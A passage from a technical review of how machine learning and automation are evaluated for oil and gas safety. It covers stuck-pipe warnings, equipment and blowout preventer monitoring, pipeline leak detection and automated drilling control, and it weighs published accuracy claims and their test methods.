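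Classifiers have few incidents to learn from. The same dataset covers 34 onshore well sites and 3,382 days but has only 43 incidents, about one every 79 days, and their causes differ.

The alternative is to model normal behaviour, as the anomaly detectors used for kicks do. Such a model can be trained without data from incidents, but a new rock formation or a change of settings can also trigger a warning.

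Hernandez-Matamoros and colleagues, a Japanese team that included the oil companies INPEX and JAPEX, compared the two designs on eight incidents. Their normal-behaviour models detected all eight, while the classifier detected five. But the team trained 160 networks and reported the best one for each incident, which a crew could not pick in advance. Its lowest alarm threshold was a level that 5% of earlier readings had exceeded, equivalent to 72 minutes a day. The comparison doesn't include a count of false alarms, so it doesn't show which design would work better on a rig.

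The Crossformer study, from the China University of Petroleum in Beijing, uses a newer kind of neural network to predict seven drilling readings up to four minutes ahead. The software adds up the relative differences between the predicted and current values and gives a warning when the total exceeds a threshold. On records from the Volve field, it warned 4.67 minutes before one incident and 23.6 minutes before another. It could not predict a third, which had no early signs.

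The researchers trained the network on the normal part of each record and tested it on what followed, so these are same-well results. They also chose some settings after the fact, and they acknowledge that nobody can tell which setting is best until the pipe is stuck. When the network predicted only one reading ahead, its error on normal data was about 0.5%, but it missed the first incident. When it predicted 45 readings ahead, its error was 35.5%, yet it warned more than seven minutes early. The network's accuracy at predicting readings was evidently a poor guide to how useful it was as an alarm.

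The driller's actions may also partly explain the 23.6-minute warning. The driller was adjusting the weight on bit at around 07:00, and the error stayed above the threshold from shortly after 07:05. The researchers based the threshold on just 11 minutes of drilling, which they had selected afterwards.

### Tests on other wells

D'Amicis and colleagues, from the Politecnico di Milano and the oil company Eni, ran a stricter test. Their software first looks for simple warning signs, such as a rise of more than 15 tonnes in hook load after a connection, or hook load that changes with the height of the travelling block, the pulley assembly that raises and lowers the string. The load hardly changes when the block lifts free pipe, but it climbs if the pipe is stuck and stretches. A hidden Markov model, which estimates an unseen state from a series of observations, then rates the well as normal,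 low danger, high danger or probable sticking.

The team tested the model on each of 13 wells in turn after training it on the other 12. The model gave one of its two highest ratings before 12 of the 20 incidents, a low-danger rating before another six, and no warning before the remaining two. The held-out tests were not fully independent, because the team chose the three-minute time window after trying several lengths, apparently on the same wells.

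Montes and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, built a system from six small models, each based on one past incident. Four of the incidents were at Utah FORGE and two were in the deepwater Gulf of Mexico. The software weights each model by how similar its well is to the current one. The team replayed data from a fifth Utah well as if it were arriving live, and the estimated risk rose over the 35 minutes before the pipe stuck. But this was only one incident, which the team had already analysed in an earlier paper, and the published risk curve covers only the trip that ended in sticking. The weighting formula as printed gives the least similar wells the most influence, the reverse of what the text describes, and it is unclear which version the software uses.

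Oil & Gas Journal's *ML, hybrid risk models predict stuck pipe* reports that an earlier model from the same university produced 88% true and 12% false warnings in four Utah wells. If these are shares of all warnings, the model's precision was 88%, but the percentages don't show how many incidents it missed.

Vendors tend to offer single cases as evidence. NOV's *DBA Stuck Pipe Pack Off Highlighted with Early Alerts Case Study* describes a Texas well in July 2025 where the software gave its first alert at 21:15 and the pipe stuck at 23:00. The crew eventually freed it. An hour and 45 minutes of warning would be valuable, but a reader also needs to know how many alerts the software raised in wells where nothing happened.

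| Study | Who ran it | Incidents with a warning | Warning time | False alarms | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez-Matamoros and colleagues | Japanese researchers and oil companies | 8 of 8, best model for each | Windows of up to 6 hours | Not counted | Past data; no split by well described |
| *Early signs of stuck pipe detection based on Crossformer* | University | 2 of 3 | 4.67 and 23.6 minutes | Not counted | Same-well |
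| D’Amicis and colleagues | University and Eni | 12 of 20, plus 6 at low danger | Not listed by incident | "A few" | Held-out well |
| Montes and colleagues | University | 1 of 1 | Risk rose over 35 minutes | Not counted | Held-out well, replayed |
| NOV | Vendor | 1 of 1 | 105 minutes | Not given | Single case from live use |

None of these studies was a prospective field trial. JPT's *Review of Stuck Pipe Prediction Methods and Future Directions* summarises a wider literature review by the three Texas researchers, which found that the field has no standard way of assessing performance and that some studies had data leakage. The service company SLB, on its product page *Stuck pipe averter (on-premises)*, calls predictions based on anomalies "unreliable and prone to false alarms". SLB has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells an alternative, but no study in the table reports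 false alarm figures that would refute it.

### Labels from the daily report

To train or test these models, researchers need to know when the pipe stuck. They usually start with the daily drilling report, in which the crew records what it did and what went wrong. D'Amicis and colleagues warn that crews may leave out minor sticking, record other problems as sticking, and write their notes at irregular times. A correct alarm before an unrecorded incident then counts as false. The researchers give these flaws as a reason for not calculating the usual alarm statistics. The flaws do make a precise rate hard to justify, but the number of alarms per well would still have been useful.

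Timing is another source of error. The classifier's developers labelled the last six minutes before sticking as dangerous, but the reports behind the Japanese dataset gave incident times only to the nearest 15 minutes. Some labels based on those times could have missed the right six minutes entirely, so the developers set the times again by hand. The six-minute window was still arbitrary, because signs can appear hours earlier. A classifier trained this way would learn to classify those earlier signs as normal.

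The wording of the reports varies too. Hoffimann, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Mining and Pattern Analysis in Drilling Reports*, analysed 9,670 daily reports from 303 wells in a field where 20 companies operated. The reports contained typing errors, abbreviations and incomplete sentences, and companies described the same well differently. The best network classified sentences as events, symptoms or actions with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 57% for labelling every sentence an action. Most of its errors confused symptoms with events, which early-warning labels need to distinguish.

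### When the crew acts on a warning

A correct alarm can look false if the crew acts on it and prevents the incident. In one well that D'Amicis and colleagues studied, the model indicated high danger but the pipe never stuck. The bit had stayed at almost the same depth for six hours, and the team thinks the crew had noticed the trouble and resolved it. The crew had no alarms from the model, because the team ran it only on past data. Such cases should be more common on rigs where the crew sees the alarms.

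Preventing incidents can greatly lower a model's measured score. Suppose that pipe would have stuck 20 times if nobody had acted. A model warns of 16 of these incidents, and the crew prevents 12. The records then show eight incidents, four of them with a warning, and 12 warnings with no incident. Measured recall is therefore 50% and measured precision 25%, although the model warned of 80% of the dangerous situations and every warning was correct. A bad model can also appear better than it is, because its developer can describe any false alarm as a prevented incident.

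Training data have the same problem. D'Amicis and colleagues labelled the three hours before each recorded incident as high danger, so if a crew prevented an incident, the hours before it could be labelled only low danger or normal. If a company retrains a model on wells where crews followed its advice, the model may learn to treat its best warning signs as harmless.

Running the model silently would keep its alarms from influencing crews, but crews would still respond to signs they noticed themselves. A more direct test would assign the alarm to some wells at random and compare how often pipe gets stuck with and without it. At one incident every 79 days, the trial would need about 3,700 days of drilling in each group, or ten rigs for a year with the alarm and ten without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved incident rate at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller study could have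 independent drilling engineers judge the readings behind each alarm without knowing what happened next.

### Watching the cuttings

Cameras at the surface show the rock itself, which hook load and torque measurements cannot do. DrillDocs sells CleanSight, a system that films the shaker (the vibrating screen that separates cuttings from mud) and uses computer vision to monitor what comes out. Fewer cuttings than expected suggest that rock is staying in the hole, while cavings suggest that the wellbore wall is breaking up.

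The oil company Aker BP is installing the system across the rigs it hires off Norway. World Oil's *Aker BP expands deployment of AI-powered drilling surveillance technology* (2026) reports that the latest installation, on the Deepsea Nordkapp, followed a trial on the Noble Integrator that reduced non-productive circulating time and improved early detection of cuttings and cavings. DrillDocs also says that the system helps reduce the risk of stuck pipe. Aker BP's decision to install more systems suggests that it found the trial worthwhile, but the article gives no figures for any of the reported benefits and describes no comparison with wells drilled without cameras.

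The cameras need to be accurate to detect a slow build-up of cuttings. At 20 m/h, the bit in the 3,000 m example well cuts about 12 litres of rock a minute. If only nine of those litres come out, 180 litres stay behind every hour. A 10% error in the camera's estimate would amount to 72 litres an hour, so a slower build-up could go unnoticed. The estimate is also delayed, because mud takes about 36 minutes to return from the bottom of that well and cuttings take longer.

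A camera at the shaker provides no new information while the pumps are off, and three of the five Utah FORGE incidents happened while crews were moving the string without pumping mud. A camera might still have helped in one of those three, which occurred in the well that Montes and colleagues used for their test. Their analysis found that a large amount of cuttings was still in the hole when circulation stopped. If the crew had seen rock still arriving at the shaker, they might have kept pumping before pulling the pipe.

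## Monitoring equipment, pipelines and workers

Operators also use anomaly detectors and cameras outside the well to monitor compressors, pumps, blowout preventers, pipelines and workers. Many in the industry regard equipment monitoring as the most mature use of AI. Companies have installed it widely, but that alone doesn't show how many faults it catches or whether it prevents accidents.

### How software detects a failing machine

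*A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) distinguishes corrective maintenance, which follows a breakdown, from preventive maintenance, which follows a schedule. Predictive maintenance uses measurements to decide when a machine needs work. It usually begins with anomaly detection:

1. Engineers collect readings such as vibration, bearing temperature and discharge pressure from a period when the machine ran well.
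2. A model learns how the readings relate, so that it can estimate each one from the others.
3. During operation, the software subtracts the estimate from the actual reading.
4. If the difference stays above a threshold, the software alerts an engineer, who decides whether the machine needs attention.

Suppose a bearing with a fixed alarm limit of 95 °C is running at 78 °C. If the model predicts 70 °C at the current load and its errors normally have a standard deviation of 2 °C, the bearing is four standard deviations hotter than predicted. The model can therefore raise an alert long before the fixed alarm does.

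*In-Situ Fault Detection of Submerged Pump Impellers Using Encapsulated Accelerometers* (2025) trained its models only on normal readings, because data from faulty oil pumps are hard to obtain and damaging a pump on purpose is difficult and wasteful.

When a machine runs in a strong, repeating cycle, an anomaly detector can mistake part of the normal cycle for a fault. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) includes the cycle in its model. It applies the method to vibration data from a four-cylinder compressor with a 2-megawatt motor, which raises the pressure of natural gas on its way to a power station. The ordinary version of the algorithm generally flagged more anomalies than the version that accounts for the cycle. The example illustrates the method but does not measure how many faults it would catch.

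The next step is to estimate remaining useful life, the time until the machine can no longer do its job. In the simplest method, an engineer extends the trend in a measurement until it reaches a limit. If vibration is 4 mm/s, rises by 0.1 mm/s a week and must not exceed 7 mm/s, the machine has 30 weeks left. If the true rise is 0.2 mm/s a week, it has only 15, so the estimate needs a range as well as a single number. A neural network can instead learn from the full histories of machines that ran until they failed, but such histories are scarce because operators try to repair machines before they fail.

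*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) tested such a network on a public benchmark of simulated aircraft engines. The network identified 24 of the 25 engines that needed maintenance and wrongly flagged three of the other 75. The researchers point out that overestimating remaining life is the dangerous error, because it can delay a repair.

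As with kicks, most alerts would be false where few machines are close to failure. If seven of 700 machines needed attention, the same error rates would give about 6.7 correct alerts and 28 false ones, so roughly one alert in five would be correct.

Amazon's experience with its own equipment was similar. *M2AD* (2025) reports that only 19.2% of alarms at one site and 23.1% at another were correct. The data had no exact record of when faults occurred, so the study compared alarms with maintenance work orders. The strict test required an alarm at least a day before the order, while the lenient test accepted any alarm within a seven-day window. Scores were higher on the lenient test, but it also accepted alarms that came too late for anyone to prepare.

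### Equinor's 700 machines

Equinor (2026) reports that it monitors more than 700 rotating machines with 24,000 sensors. It estimates the benefit at $120 million since 2020, or about $29,000 per machine per year over six years. This is more than a third of the $330 million it attributes to AI in industrial processes over the same period. The company says it mainly uses "traditional" machine learning on its operating data.

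The announcement says that monitoring improves safety and reduces the risk of sudden shutdowns, but it does not give the number of failures, false alarms or shutdowns, or explain how Equinor calculated the savings. On a separate page, Equinor says its monitoring tool, Prevent, helped detect more than 200 failures on heavy rotating equipment in 2022. However, engineers were already monitoring these machines manually and might have found many of the same faults. Estimating the tool's effect would require the rate of unplanned shutdowns per machine before and after its introduction, preferably alongside the rate for similar machines without it.

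Checking alerts also requires good repair records. If a failure report doesn't clearly identify the part that failed, it is hard to tell whether an alert about a bearing was right. In *AI in maintenance management in Equinor*, a presentation at an event of the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, Landstad and Knutsen describe a project that uses AI to identify which parts failed in reported equipment failures.

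Results are hard to compare across the wider field, too. In *Comprehensive evaluations of condition monitoring-based technologies in industrial maintenance*, Dadfarnia, Sharp and Herrmann (2025) reviewed how researchers evaluate these technologies and saw a need for a common set of items to report.

### What monitoring can show about a blowout preventer

Operators can assess a compressor's condition while it runs, but a blowout preventer is idle most of the time. Its rams, the steel blocks that close on or around the pipe, may not move for days. Argonne National Laboratory's *Examination of Blowout Preventer Pressure Test Frequency* (2019), a study for BSEE, describes the two routine tests. In a function test, the crew closes and reopens each ram. In a pressure test, the crew also applies pressure to the closed ram, first low and then high, because some designs seal better when well pressure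 helps push them shut.

| Check | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Loss of hydraulic pressure, larger fluid leaks, electrical faults | Whether a ram at rest will move when needed |
| Function test | The controls work and the ram closes and opens | Whether the rubber seals hold pressure |
| Pressure test | The seals held the test pressure that day | Whether later damage has weakened them |

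Companies have tried to get more information from the pressure test itself. Park, Bade and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Condition Monitoring of Blowout Preventer Wellbore Packers*, a 2018 paper from Schlumberger, wrote software that finds each test in the sensor record and measures how fast the pressure falls. It then calculates a health index:

index = (measured loss rate − permitted loss rate) ÷ permitted loss rate, or zero if the loss is within the limit.

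With a limit of 1.3 bar a minute, a seal that loses 2.6 bar a minute scores 1. The index adds a second term if the pressure hold was too short. A seal scores zero until its loss rate exceeds the limit, so any gradual wear before then can in principle be seen in the loss rate but not in the index.

The team applied the method to a year of data from a working rig. No seal failed that year, so the data could not show whether the software would have warned of a failure. The high index values came from noisy readings, and the measurements hardly changed when the crew replaced one seal as a precaution. Park and colleagues also warn that rubber can work acceptably until it suddenly ruptures, in which case there may be no trend to detect.

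US failure reports show how much crews still depend on scheduled checks to find faults. Operators in the Gulf of Mexico must report faults in well control equipment to the SafeOCS scheme. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023) counts 337 reports for 2023, or 20.6 per 1,000 days of blowout preventer use. Between 2017 and 2023, crews found 79.8% of faults in subsea systems during maintenance, inspection and testing while the equipment was not in operation.

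About half of the subsea faults were external leaks, nearly all of control fluid. Some leaks were too small for instruments to detect during operations, though crews could sometimes see them once the equipment was on deck. Inaccurate indications from sensors and displays made up 3% of subsea faults over the whole period and 6.9% in 2023.

*SafeOCS, False Root Causes, and Blowout Repeats* (Clark, 2026) gives newer figures from the same scheme. Between August 2024 and July 2025, scheduled checks found 81.9% of reported faults and predictive maintenance found 4.4%. Clark writes for a company that sells training in failure investigation, but he criticizes how companies classify causes, and the detection figures do not obviously help that argument. The 4.4% shows that predictive software played a small part in finding reported faults, but it does not measure the software's recall, because the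 figures don't show how many of the rigs had it.

### Finding a leak in a pipeline

The oldest approach to leak detection is a flow balance. Over any period, the fluid that enters a pipeline must either leave it or stay inside:

leak rate = flow in − flow out − rate of increase of fluid stored in the line.

The amount of fluid stored in the line matters because pressure compresses the fluid, especially gas. Meter error limits how small a leak the method can detect. If a line carries 1,000 m³ an hour and each of its two meters has an independent error of 0.5%, the combined error is about 7 m³ an hour. A leak of 2 m³ an hour could go undetected while releasing 48 m³ a day. Averaging over a longer time reduces random error, but it delays the alarm and doesn't correct for a meter that always reads high.

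The pressure-wave method is faster. A sudden rupture causes a drop in pressure that travels both ways along the pipe at the speed of sound in the fluid. If the pipe has length L, the wave speed is a, and the drop reaches the inlet at time t₁ and the outlet at t₂, the distance of the leak from the inlet is

x = ½ [L + a × (t₁ − t₂)].

If a pressure drop reaches the inlet of a 10 km pipe four seconds before it reaches the outlet, and the wave travels at 1,000 m/s, the drop started 3 km from the inlet. A pinhole that opens slowly through corrosion may not produce a sharp wave, and a pump or valve can produce one when there is no leak. Leaks are even harder to detect this way in mixtures of gas and liquid, because bubbles weaken the wave and slugs of liquid cause their own pressure swings.

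Machine-learning models are trained to detect subtler patterns in the same pressure signals. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) audited a model with a published accuracy of 100%. Both the audit and the original study came from the same research programme and used the same equipment, a six-metre loop of 51 mm pipe carrying air and water. Holes of 1.8 mm and 3 mm served as leaks, and two sensors took two pressure readings a second. The model used five seconds of readings to classify the pipe as having no leaks, one leak or two.

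The original test used later readings from flow conditions that were also in the training data. Suleiman and colleagues instead left out one combination of air and water speeds at a time, trained on the other 14 and tested on the missing one.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original published result, nine flow conditions | 100% |
| Audit, flow conditions seen in training | 93.3% |
| Audit, unseen flow conditions, all 15 | 59.1% |
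| Audit, unseen flow conditions, the original nine | 50.9% |
| Guessing among three equally common answers | 33.3% |

On unseen conditions, the model raised a false alarm in 34.1% of leak-free windows and missed 10.2% of windows with a leak. On a live pipeline checked every five seconds, that false alarm rate would produce about 5,900 false flags a day before any flags are grouped. Changing the algorithm did not restore the lost accuracy. The most accurate of the nine algorithms reached 61.6%, though a neural network with similar accuracy had a false alarm rate of only 16.4%.

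About 90% of the fall in accuracy came from how the data were divided. The rest came from removing the air and water speeds as inputs, which a real system might legitimately use. The dataset had one 30-second recording for each combination of flow condition and leak state, or 22.5 minutes in all. The original test included parts of each recording in both the training and the test data, so it had the same weakness as a same-well test of a drilling model.

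The audit is strong evidence against the 100% figure but weak evidence about real pipelines, which are far longer and carry other fluids. The researchers warn against using their error rates to judge readiness for use and call for a field study with an alarm threshold agreed beforehand.

Gas sensors outside the pipe can also detect leaks. *Wireless Gas Leak Detection and Localization* (2026) describes a test in which gas was released at two points beneath a grid of 20 sensors. The most balanced configuration of one algorithm detected 55 of 60 releases after an average of 108 seconds and gave seven false alarms in three days, or about 70 a month. The paper describes this rate as excessive and suggests a goal of one false alarm per plant per month, or even per year.

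They also report configurations that gave no false alarms, some of which also detected every release. But the test lasted only three days and included 60 releases. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, and the true false alarm rate could be as high as one a day, so the test was too short to show that a detector meets a monthly target.

### Cameras for gas, corrosion and people

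Satellites can detect large methane leaks far from any ground sensor, because methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light. Simple filters that detect this absorption also respond to some soils and roofs, which causes false alarms. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) used neural networks on images from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. The conventional filter produced more than 79,000 false alarms on the test images, while the best network for reducing them produced about 5,600, a 93% reduction. The researchers counted any overlap with a known plume as a detection, so the test provides little evidence of how well the network outlines a plume.

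Analysts have to check these detections, and before automation some EMIT images went unreviewed for more than a month, according to *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026). The new system detected a very large leak of 21 February 2026 three days later. That is fast enough to find an unreported leak and limit the emissions, but much too slow to protect workers from a fire.

Image recognition models used on site are trained on photographs in which people have marked what the model should recognize. For corrosion, a network learns to classify each pixel as rust or sound surface. It can then measure the rusty area and compare it with last year's image, but it cannot detect rust under insulation. Inspectors also still need another method, such as ultrasound, to measure the thickness of the remaining steel.

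To check protective equipment, the software finds each person in the image and looks for a helmet in the upper part of the area that person occupies. If a camera records 2,000 sightings of people a day and 1% of them show someone without a helmet, a system that detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest gives 19 correct alerts and about 40 false ones a day.

To detect people in danger zones, the software estimates where a person's feet touch the floor, converts that point to a position on a site plan and checks whether it lies inside a marked area. Delay matters more here than when checking for helmets. A person moving at 1.4 m/s walks 0.7 m during half a second of processing, and another 1.4 m if they take a second to react to the alarm. The marked area therefore has to extend at least 2 m beyond the hazard, unless the system stops the machinery itself. A useful field test would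 include darkness, rain, dirty lenses and people partly hidden by equipment.

### Which use is the most mature

The four uses differ in how easily a company can learn from its mistakes.

| Use | How often the event occurs | Can anyone check the truth? | Basis for an independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating machinery | Often across a large fleet | Partly; an inspection shows the fault, but early repair hides when the machine would have failed | Public benchmarks, though reporting varies |
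| Blowout preventers | Component faults often; failure in an emergency very rarely | Often, at the next function or pressure test | Mandatory failure reports, which do not score monitoring software |
| Pipelines and gas | Leaks rarely on any one line | Yes for deliberate releases; a small real leak can stay hidden | Controlled releases of known size |
| Cameras on equipment and people | Rust and missing helmets often; serious injuries rarely | Usually, from the footage or a closer inspection | Staged entries and marked samples |

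Independent testing is most advanced for gas leak detection. Colorado State University runs a site called METEC, where researchers release known amounts of methane to test other developers' detectors. Machinery faults are harder to reproduce for testing because few owners will let outsiders damage a working compressor.

Equipment monitoring is mature, as is commonly thought, if maturity means years of routine use on many machines. The events it detects are also frequent enough for engineers to improve the software from experience. But Equinor's published figures do not show how often its alerts are wrong or how many failures it misses, whereas controlled gas releases can measure both kinds of error in leak detection.

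### Downtime, accidents and skipped inspections

Savings from avoided downtime mostly come from preventing frequent, expensive faults, while major accident risk depends on rare events in which several barriers fail together. When a compressor trips, the company loses production, but the trip may keep people safe. A monitoring system could prevent 50 such trips and save millions of dollars without changing the chance of a blowout. Another could prevent a disaster by finding one faulty emergency valve, even if it saved no money that year.

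Preventing breakdowns can also make work safer, because urgent repairs and restarts expose workers to hazards. Some machine faults are also dangerous in themselves. *HSE*, a Maritime Executive article on an accident aboard the rig Deepsea Atlantic, reports that a motor failure caused the hoist to drop a blowout preventer and 400 feet (about 120 m) of riser onto the seabed. A company that wants to claim a safety benefit should therefore count dangerous faults separately from those that only stop production.

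A missed fault matters more once a company relies on the model to decide when to inspect. Suppose a model catches 90 of 100 faults and routine inspections catch eight of the other ten, so two get through. If the company stops routine inspections, all ten get through, even though the model's recall is still 90%. The company also loses its best way to find what the model missed, while ageing equipment may be making the model less accurate.

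In *Equinor Boosts Asset Performance with Condition-Based Maintenance*, published by the software vendor SAP, an Equinor engineer describes the company's wish to move from monitoring the condition of its machines to basing maintenance on it. This may be a sensible way to save money on a spare pump, but for equipment that has to work in an emergency, the company needs to know which faults the sensors cannot detect.

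US rules already let operators test blowout preventers less often if they monitor them continuously. Under eCFR's *What are the BOP system testing requirements?*, most components need a pressure test at least every 14 days, and the pipe rams need a function test every seven days in between. An operator can apply to test every 21 days instead if it has a monitoring plan with continuous sensor surveillance, real-time analysis, failure tracking and quarterly reports to BSEE. The rule lists the required tools but sets no minimum share of faults that they must detect.

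A fault that arises at a random time and is found only at the next pressure test stays hidden for half the test interval on average, which is 7 days under the normal schedule and 10.5 days under the longer one. If monitoring immediately reveals a share c of these faults, the average under the longer schedule falls to (1 − c) × 10.5 days. Monitoring must therefore reveal at least one third of the faults to bring the average back to 7 days.

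Argonne supports a longer interval for other reasons. It found that seals fail mainly because of particular events and well conditions rather than time, and that crews routinely discover failures in other ways. Fewer tests would also reduce the hazards of high-pressure work and save the industry an estimated $410 million a year. But the study's reliability data came only from rigs on the 14-day schedule, and it carries a notice that it does not represent agency policy.

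The one-third target may be hard to reach for the rubber seals. Park and colleagues' method gets its information from the pressure tests, and an operator that tests every 21 days instead of every 14 cuts the number of routine tests from about 26 a year to 17, which leaves the method with less data.

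## Automated drilling and language-model assistants in use

Companies now use software that runs the pumps and the hoist on working wells, mainly to steer the bit and carry out routine steps such as moving pipe. A driller may have only seconds to check what this software does, whereas an engineer who receives an alert about a worn bearing usually has days to check it. Companies have also begun to use language models to search well records, write reports and suggest what to do next. Nearly all the published results come from companies that make or use the systems.

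### The control loop

Automated drilling control software works in a loop, reading the sensors, estimating the condition of the well, calculating safe limits and sending commands to the machinery. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), from the research institute NORCE, describes a complete version of this loop, with models that update one to five times a second.

The model of the well estimates quantities that no sensor measures, such as the pressure along the open hole. Like the physics-based kick detectors, it corrects itself using the available sensor readings. One correction factor, for friction in the annulus, equals 1 when the hole is clean and has its planned width. A value above 1 suggests a blockage, and a value below 1 suggests that the hole has widened.

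The software uses this estimate to calculate limits for the pumps, the rotation and the hoist. In the 3,000 m example well, where the rock fractures at 38 MPa, mud of 1,230 kg/m³ exerts about 36.2 MPa when still. If the driller requests a pump rate that would add 2 MPa of friction, the software sends the pumps a lower rate. It also limits how quickly the pumps speed up after a connection, because standing mud gels and takes extra pressure to move. It limits pipe speed too, because lowering the string raises the pressure in the hole and lifting it can draw fluid in.

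When a reading leaves its calculated range, the software starts a programmed response. If the pipe pulls too hard, the hoist moves it the other way. If torque is too high, the drive stops, the string unwinds and the bit comes off the bottom. If pressure is too high, the pumps slow down. When these steps fail, the system enters a safe mode that should keep the well from getting worse while the driller takes over.

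The NORCE team included the safe mode because drillers lose track of the well's condition while software is in control. SLB executive Rakesh Jaggi told Fortune (2025) that during automated drilling, "You basically sit back in the chair, take it easy". However, the driller may have to take over when the well is hardest to understand.

The NORCE system also chooses how aggressively to drill, by minimising

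expected time = drilling time + sum of (probability of each problem × time needed to fix it).

A 1,400 m section takes 70 hours to drill at 20 m/h and 50 hours at 28 m/h. If the higher speed raises the chance of a 200-hour stuck-pipe incident from 5% to 20%, the expected total is 80 hours at the lower speed and 90 hours at the higher one. Minimising expected time is therefore better than maximising speed alone. But the formula counts every problem only as lost hours and gives no separate weight to deaths or pollution, so protection against them depends on the limits.

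The design does not cover well control or tripping, which is moving the drill string in and out of the hole. Half the kicks in Shell's deepwater data occurred during tripping. The team tested the design only on a simulated rig.

Any such loop also depends on its sensors. At an industry panel in August 2026, the consultant John de Wardt cited a 2014 study of six rigs in which about 24% of the data, including torque and pit volumes, were inaccurate. Whitfield (2026) reports in *AI still requires human expertise to close the loop, says industry panel* that the industry has since worked on the problem, but that de Wardt still considers the data too poor for automation. No newer measurement accompanied the 24% figure.

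### Levels of automation

The industry has several scales of automation. The NORCE team cites one that runs from level 1, fully manual, to level 10, where a computer does everything. The scale in JPT's *Automation-Adoption Approach Maps Human/System Interaction* has nine points and covers four functions. *Directional Drilling Automation* (Chmela, Kern and colleagues, 2020) lists these functions as acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Separating them is useful because a system may automate the analysis completely and still leave every action to the driller.

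Steering has its own automation scale. A rotary steerable system is a tool near the bit that steers while the whole drill string turns. JPT's *Level 3 Automation Achieved in Rotary-Steerable-System Downhole Control* summarises an SLB paper that ranks these tools as follows.

| Level | What the tool does | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the crew steers with surface settings | Before the late 1990s |
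| 1 | Measures its direction and carries out commands | Late 1990s |
| 2 | Holds a straight line at a set angle | 2003 |
| 3 | Drills a planned curve | 2020; from vertical in 2024 |
| 4 | Switches between all its modes along the path | In development |
| 5 | Drills the well with minimal supervision | A goal |

"Level 3" is therefore unclear unless the scale is named. On this scale it describes only the steering, so the pumps on the same rig may be entirely manual.

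Companies use the word "autonomous" loosely. In *Where automation ends and truly autonomous drilling begins*, Ziad Akkaoui of SLB (2026) writes that much of what the industry calls autonomy is advanced automation of separate tasks. Akkaoui gives the example of a speed optimiser that drills too fast for the steering software to hold its course, while cuttings build up in the hole. The driller then has to resolve the conflicts between the programs, which can be harder than drilling manually. The scale in SLB's *Beyond automation* reserves "full autonomy" for a system that handles any scenario at least as well as people do, which the company says it is still working towards.

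*Taxonomy Describing Levels of Autonomous Drilling Systems*, a peer-reviewed proposal by de Wardt, Cayeux and colleagues, would score systems on traits such as situational awareness, risk management and planning. Under the proposal, an autonomous system can work with people but must have independent authority to make and carry out decisions. A safety reviewer most needs to know whether a product has this authority, whatever the product is called.

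### Rules, physics and machine learning

Companies use the term AI for three quite different methods of running a drilling machine. De Wardt told the August panel that the label often serves to make ordinary software sound advanced.

Software built on fixed rules carries out a set step under set conditions. Morten Welmer, technology chief of the Norwegian automation company Sekal, describes software that moves pipe on a planned schedule regardless of changes in the well. SLB's steering tool is more responsive, because it measures its angle, compares it with the target and adjusts. But this method is conventional feedback control, and JPT's description of the tool mentions no model trained on data.

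Physics-based software calculates its limits from equations for fluid flow, heat and forces. *Drilling automation can now integrate predictive intelligence for faster decision making* (Welmer, 2026) describes Sekal's DrillTronics as software of this kind, continually recalibrated with live readings. Halliburton's LOGIX platform steers partly by inversion, which means finding the arrangement of rock layers that best explains the tool's readings.

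Language-model assistants use machine learning, but some drilling products may not. SLB describes its directional drilling system as AI. JPT's *New Papers Show Automated, Autonomous Drilling Systems Headed in Right Direction* names three parts of the system: a method for combining sensor data, a generator of well paths and a controller that corrects deviations. Each could be built with or without a trained model.

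The distinction affects testing. A fixed rule can fail in a situation its designers did not foresee, so testers need to search for such situations. With a physics-based model, they need to enter wrong mud properties or readings from a faulty pressure gauge. They need to test a trained model on the held-out wells discussed earlier and retest it each time the developer retrains it.

### Automated wells off Norway and elsewhere

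In February 2025, Halliburton (2025) announced that it and Sekal had delivered a well for Equinor on the Norwegian continental shelf using the world's first automated on-bottom drilling system, one that works while the bit is cutting rock. The system linked automatic steering, DrillTronics and the rig's control system.

Welmer describes three Norwegian cases, but software controlled the machinery in only one of them. In another, a driller used an advisory screen to restart the pumps gently after the hole had collapsed around a liner, a type of casing. In the third, the crew turned the pipe faster for 15 to 20 minutes, based on a simulation, and the equivalent density of the circulating mud fell from 1.482 to 1.466 times that of water. One would expect this fall if cuttings had left the hole, but Welmer doesn't describe a similar section where the crew didn't turn the pipe faster.

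The automated case was a long horizontal well at the Troll field, where software controlled the speed of the pipe as it moved through the open hole. The pipe averaged 830 m/h, a record according to Welmer, and its speed was 96% of the calculated limit. Running this close to the limit is efficient if the model is right, but if the model set the limit more than about 4% too high, the pipe was moving faster than was safe for the well. The limit may already include a safety margin, but Welmer does not give one.

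JPT's *Halliburton Reports Fully Automated Well Placement Offshore Guyana* (March 2026) describes a well that Halliburton and Sekal worked on with ExxonMobil. Their software steered the bit within the reservoir and controlled drilling and pipe movement. JPT's *Drilling Automation Is the Future, But ExxonMobil Finds Gaps To Fill* (2020) describes an older ExxonMobil programme that automated pipe handling. The companies themselves reported all the results below.

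| Operation | Reported result | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halliburton and Sekal, Guyana | Reservoir section drilled about 15% faster; pipe movement took about 33% less time | The plan, for drilling; not stated for pipe movement | JPT |
| Halliburton, Permian Basin | Drilling speed up 20% on average | "Human-led operations" | JPT |
| SLB, Middle East reservoir section | Drilling speed up 98%; nearly 4 days saved | A benchmark of 7.5 days from other wells | Akkaoui |
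| SLB, 12-well offshore campaign | Drilling speed up 25% and 48% | Advisory mode and manual drilling | JPT |
| SLB, 21 steering runs | 33% fewer commands from the surface | Over 10,000 manual runs | JPT |
| ExxonMobil, one location | Median connection time down 20% | Not stated | JPT |

### Looking for a control group

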